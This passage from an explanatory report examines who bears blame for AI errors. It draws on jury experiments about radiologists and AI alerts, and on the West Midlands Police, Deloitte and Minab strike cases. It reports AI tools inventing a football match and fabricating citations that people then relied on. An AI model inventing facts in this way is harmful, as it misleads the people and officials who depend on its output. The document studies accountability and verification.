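| The tool did worse than the developer promised | The developer | Often the hospital or radiologist, because claims over software are difficult | The developer pays, even if it took care |
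| The tool worked as promised, and a careful radiologist also missed the bleed | Nobody, once the scan was under way | Nobody | Nothing |

Liability matches control most closely when the radiologist is careless and least closely when the tool is faulty. In a study of 18 American and European surgeons described by Medical Economics, most doubted that manufacturers would bear much liability unless there was a clear defect, and they generally accepted that they were ultimately responsible. The EU directive should correct much of this mismatch between liability and control for newer tools, but it does not cover hospitals that overwork their staff, so a patient suing over that must still prove that the hospital was negligent.

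In the last row, the patient has a permanent injury and nobody to claim against. The hospital could have paid for an immediate second reading, but a court may not find that arranging one within a few days was negligent. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation schemes might suit some AI injuries better than negligence law. Sweden's patient insurance scheme already pays for some avoidable injuries without proof of negligence, so a patient at the Stockholm hospital might be compensated for a missed bleed when an English or American court would award nothing.

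## How blame has been assigned in jury experiments and public cases

Courts have decided so few cases about clinical AI that most of the evidence on how jurors would assign blame comes from experiments. Researchers write a short account of a malpractice case, change one detail between groups and ask members of the public whether the doctor was at fault.

### A radiologist who misses what the AI found

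Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues (2025) ran the experiment closest to the missed-bleed example, with 1,334 US adults. According to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, 652 of them read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and 682 about one who missed a cancer. Each person read one of five versions and decided whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows the share who sided with the patient.

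| What participants learned about the AI | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist didn't use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI missed it too | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI missed it too, and 1% of its "clear" results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but half of its alerts are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI also missed the bleed, this neither clearly helped nor clearly hurt the radiologist, since chance could explain the gap between 50% and 56.3%. The radiologist fared much worse after missing a bleed that the AI had found. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty" and suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic that gets everything right.

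Telling participants about the AI's false alarms removed the penalty in the bleed case. It made much less difference in the cancer case, where the share siding with the patient fell by less than six percentage points. With about 136 people reading each version, that drop could easily be due to chance.

It is fair to tell a jury the false-alarm rate, because the rate shows that a careful radiologist has to reject many alerts. With the Annalise tool, the share of false alerts could be higher than the half described in the experiment.

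The 1% figure is easier to misunderstand. If 50 of 1,000 patients had a bleed, a tool with both of the experiment's error rates would miss about nine of them, or 18%. Jurors who hear "1%" may think the tool misses almost no bleeds, and conclude that any bleed it missed must have been nearly invisible. An expert witness would need to explain the difference between the 1% and the 18%.

### Reading the scan twice

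Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether the radiologist's way of working affects blame. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 people read about a 50-year-old with stroke symptoms. The AI correctly flagged a bleed on the scan, but the radiologist did not see it. The patient received a drug that makes bleeding worse and suffered permanent brain damage.

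In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after. Among participants given the first version, 106 of 142 (75%) sided with the patient, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) given the second. The 53% is close to the share who blamed a radiologist working without AI in the earlier experiment, as AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) points out.

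AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine. This explanation is odd because the radiologist rejected the AI's result in both versions. Participants may have thought two readings showed more care. The experiment also can't separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading before seeing the AI's answer.

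The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the second reading protected only the radiologist. A hospital could adopt double reading to do better in court without catching any more bleeds. It would also lose some of the time the AI was meant to save. According to AJMC, it is unknown whether reading twice reduces blame when the AI misses the bleed too.

### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

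An older experiment was about treatment instead of diagnosis. Some legal scholars had expected malpractice law to discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because the law favours standard care. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this expectation on a representative sample of US adults in March 2020.

Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg), and the doctor accepted or rejected the advice. The treatment harmed her in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision, so a higher score means less blame.

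Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with a US sample surveyed in 2023.

| AI's advice | Doctor's response | Dose the patient got | Rating in 2020 | Rating in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Accepted | Standard | 5.77 | 5.45 |
| Standard dose | Rejected | Unusual | 3.87 | 4.74 |
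| Unusual dose | Accepted | Unusual | 5.09 | 5.16 |
| Unusual dose | Rejected | Standard | 4.55 | 5.03 |

In 2020, people rated a doctor who followed the AI's advice to give five times the usual dose slightly higher than one who rejected that advice and gave the standard dose. By 2023, they rated the two about equally. When the AI advised the standard dose, the doctor who rejected its advice was rated lowest of all in both years, but the gap between that doctor and one who accepted the advice shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71.

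Americans may have become less inclined to assume that the AI was right, though the two surveys also worded the question differently. Even the newer answers are three years old, and people have gained much more experience of AI since. Neither survey included a doctor who worked without AI, so the results don't show whether using AI raises or lowers blame overall.

Tacconelli and colleagues also surveyed 248 German physicians, because German courts rely heavily on judge-appointed medical experts. The physicians were more lenient overall, but they too rated accepting standard advice (6.03) above rejecting it (5.31). Medical training evidently doesn't remove the tendency to blame a colleague who departs from both the AI and standard care.

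### From vignettes to real juries

Researchers use invented cases mainly because most malpractice claims settle privately and those that reach court can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The experiments are still relevant to claims that settle, because lawyers negotiate according to what they think a jury would do.

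But participants in these experiments read a few paragraphs by themselves. They didn't see the scan or hear opposing experts argue about whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed. The radiologist Leonard Berlin, quoted in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, observed that once somebody points out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse the radiologist who missed it.

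AI could make that problem worse. A radiologist can normally reply that the bleed is obvious only in hindsight. But if an AI tool marked the bleed before the radiologist finished the report, the patient's lawyer can show the jury that mark.

Real jurors also have to reach a verdict together, which could magnify a difference in individual opinion. If 56.3% of people would side with the patient, a random jury of 12 has about a 56% chance of starting with a majority on the patient's side. If 72.9% would, the chance is about 92%. If juries usually reach the verdict their initial majority favoured, a moderate change in individual opinion could change many verdicts. Deliberation could also reduce the difference, for example if one juror pointed out that AI tools raise many false alarms.

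These experiments are better evidence that the AI's result affects blame than of how often patients would win. In all of them, the patient had already been harmed, so they also can't show how likely a doctor is to face a claim.

### The incentive to agree with the AI

Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because "this will be used against you" if they are wrong. A radiologist who correctly rejects a false alarm gets no comparable reward, because a patient without a bleed has no missed diagnosis to sue over.

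The safest response to a doubtful alert may be to order another test. If half of a tool's bleed alerts are false and the radiologist orders a test after every alert, half of those tests will be unnecessary. Baird notes that unnecessary tests cause patients anxiety and discomfort and raise health care costs for everyone.

Deferring to the AI can sometimes help patients. In the kidney trial by Bentegeac and colleagues, doctors often rejected the AI's good advice, and some pressure to accept it might have helped. But the same pressure could stop doctors from correcting the AI's errors.

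### West Midlands Police and a match that never took place

Outside the courts, politicians, inspectors and government departments have had to decide who was to blame for AI errors. In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police wanted to keep visiting fans away from a football match in Birmingham between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. On 16 October the local Safety Advisory Group, which advises the city council on safety at sports grounds, agreed.

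On 24 October the force gave the group a written report that cited a nonexistent match, against West Ham in 2023, as Maccabi's last in Britain. Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, had generated the false information.

*Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), a letter from the chief inspector of police, lists eight inaccuracies in the report. *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (Home Affairs Committee, 2026), the result of a parliamentary inquiry, traces some of the claims about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam to Copilot as well. Other errors were human. The report said that 5,000 Dutch officers had policed the Amsterdam match, a figure the chief constable later called a "professional assumption", but Dutch police told inspectors the number was 1,200.

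The invented match can't have caused the original ban, because the group had made that decision eight days earlier. But a letter the force sent on 10 October contained several inaccuracies, some of which came from an AI search, according to the committee. Cooke found that the force's spoken briefing on 16 October didn't repeat them, but thought they would have been in the commanders' minds. The group intended to use the later report to reconsider the ban from scratch.

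Anyone could have checked the West Ham claim against a list of past matches, without knowing how Copilot works. The staff member who did the research and the officers who wrote and approved the report all had the chance to do so. The force's intelligence unit should also have validated the material, but some of it never went through the unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence did not help prepare the report. The committee also criticised the Safety Advisory Group for accepting the police's evidence without challenging it enough.

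Cooke blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits existing beliefs. The force already saw the visiting fans as unusually dangerous, so false claims about them didn't seem suspicious. A professional with strong expectations may be especially likely to miss an AI error that fits those expectations.

The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first told the committee that the West Ham claim came from "social media scraping". In January 2026 he said that the force did not use AI and that the claim came from a Google search. Six days later he wrote to correct this. The committee accepted that he hadn't deliberately misled it, but criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity".

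Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood said she had no confidence in the West Midlands police chief, according to Black Country Radio's *Home Secretary Shabana Mahmood says she has no confidence in police chief*. He stepped down that month, and the Coventry Observer's *Ex-West Midlands Police Chief Handed £57,800 on Departure* (2026) reports that he received £57,800 on leaving.

In August 2026 the police watchdog, the IOPC, said it was investigating Guildford, three serving officers and a staff member. It alleges that the staff member took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. Guildford, the staff member and one of the three officers could face findings of gross misconduct. The IOPC has not decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

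These inquiries focused on the police and the council, not on Microsoft, and examined the force's own checks. The inspectorate's final report, described in Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026), recommends that chief constables require robust quality checks on intelligence prepared with AI. It also recommends that members of safety groups declare their use of AI and have a person verify the output.

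West Midlands Police has since banned AI from similar intelligence work. The ban alone may achieve little, because the committee saw evidence that the use of Copilot was already unauthorised. If staff followed a rule requiring them to declare AI use, the next reader would at least know where to look for mistakes.

### Deloitte's report to the Australian government

In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte was therefore a system-level checker, and its account of its findings contained errors.

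According to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*, Deloitte's report came out in July 2025, and by August it was clear that some of its references didn't exist. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hadn't caught them in its own checks. Letters released by DEWR show that it demanded an urgent response from Deloitte after a journalist passed on an academic's concerns. The academic specialised in welfare, so expertise in the subject was enough to raise those concerns.

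The department had known about some of the AI use. HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse* reports that the department had approved AI for technical tasks, such as reading computer code, within its own secure system. But Deloitte told the Department of Finance, which was also investigating, that it had used AI tools to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. Deloitte confirmed that these tools had probably contributed to the errors.

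This shows that approval of a model for one task may not cover another. A model that helps a programmer understand code may still invent a reference, and testing it on code gives little evidence about whether its citations are real. Whoever prepared the report should have looked up each citation, as a lawyer should before filing a brief.

Deloitte answered for the report as a firm. A DEWR spokesperson told CFO Dive that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000, or about 22% of the price, which left it with roughly A$340,000. The Australian Greens, an opposition party, called the refund "measly" in a press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (2025), which also says that Finance officials described the firm's behaviour as "troubling".

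People disagreed about how much the errors mattered. RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025) quotes a department spokesman who said that the substance and recommendations stood, and a critic who replied that nobody could trust recommendations built on a flawed and originally undisclosed method. A false reference gives readers a reason to doubt how carefully Deloitte checked everything else, though it doesn't prove that the firm misread the computer code. Most readers can't inspect the code themselves.

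The department published a corrected version in October, with more than a dozen errors removed, according to Region. DEWR's *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) records further corrections in February 2026, though it doesn't attribute them to AI. The two departments established which tools Deloitte had used and for what. A fuller examination would also have covered how the firm reviews AI-assisted work and whether its reports for other clients contained similar errors.

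### The strike on a school in Minab

The third case involves far greater harm, and much less is publicly known about it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, a November 2026 Newsweek article, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

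The cause is disputed. Press reports based on accounts from US officials, not on an inquiry, attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

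So the first question, what the AI produced, has no public answer. Maven might have suggested the school as a target, failed to flag that the information about it was old, or had nothing to do with the error.

The press reports and Palantir's denial could both be partly true. If the information about the building was out of date, the software could have worked as designed and still presented a school as a military site. Responsibility would then fall mainly on whoever had to keep the information current and whoever approved the strike without a recent check. The software's design would still matter, because a system can show users how old its information is.

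The pace of the strikes also matters in deciding who should have checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If one analyst needed half an hour to check each target, checking them all would take 500 hours, which is an eight-hour shift for about 63 analysts. Planners may have checked many of the targets before the war, so these figures don't prove that anyone rushed. An investigator would therefore need to know how many people were checking and when they last looked at each site.

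Without that information, the fact that a human made the final decision is little help in assigning blame. The person who approved the strike might have ignored a clear warning, or been another moral crumple zone, blamed for the behaviour of a system they had little control over.

### How far blame travelled

| | West Midlands Police | Deloitte | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual user | A staff member is under investigation | The department dealt with the firm | No official finding published |
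| Organisation and its head | The chief constable left and is under investigation | The firm refunded about 22% of the price | No official finding published |
| Supplier of the AI | The inquiries concentrated on others | Not part of the refund | Palantir denies fault; Anthropic's chief executive didn't know Claude's role |
| System-level checks | Inspectors examined the force's intelligence checks and recommended new ones | Officials examined which tools the firm used and for what | Any official review remains unpublished |

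In the first two cases, blame extended beyond the person who used the AI. The chief constable left his job before the watchdog had announced an investigation into the staff member, and Deloitte paid as a firm. One reason is that both organisations had put their names to the work. Another is that they were slow to give a full account of how they had used AI and, like the lawyer in *Fletcher*, were blamed partly for how they explained themselves.

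The AI suppliers largely escaped blame in both cases, which is reasonable because users could have found the errors by looking up a match or a reference. It would be less reasonable if users had no independent way to check. None of the published inquiries measured how often the AI tools invented facts in this kind of work. Another police force or consulting firm could therefore learn from them that a person must check the output, but not how many mistakes to expect.

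The three well-known cases show how much depends on whether outsiders can see the evidence. Journalists could ask the Dutch police what had happened in Amsterdam, and an academic could look for Deloitte's sources. But the military holds the records that would show why a missile hit the school in Minab, and nearly nine months after the war began the Pentagon had not published what it found in them. Three such cases can't show how organisations usually respond to AI errors, because most errors never become public.
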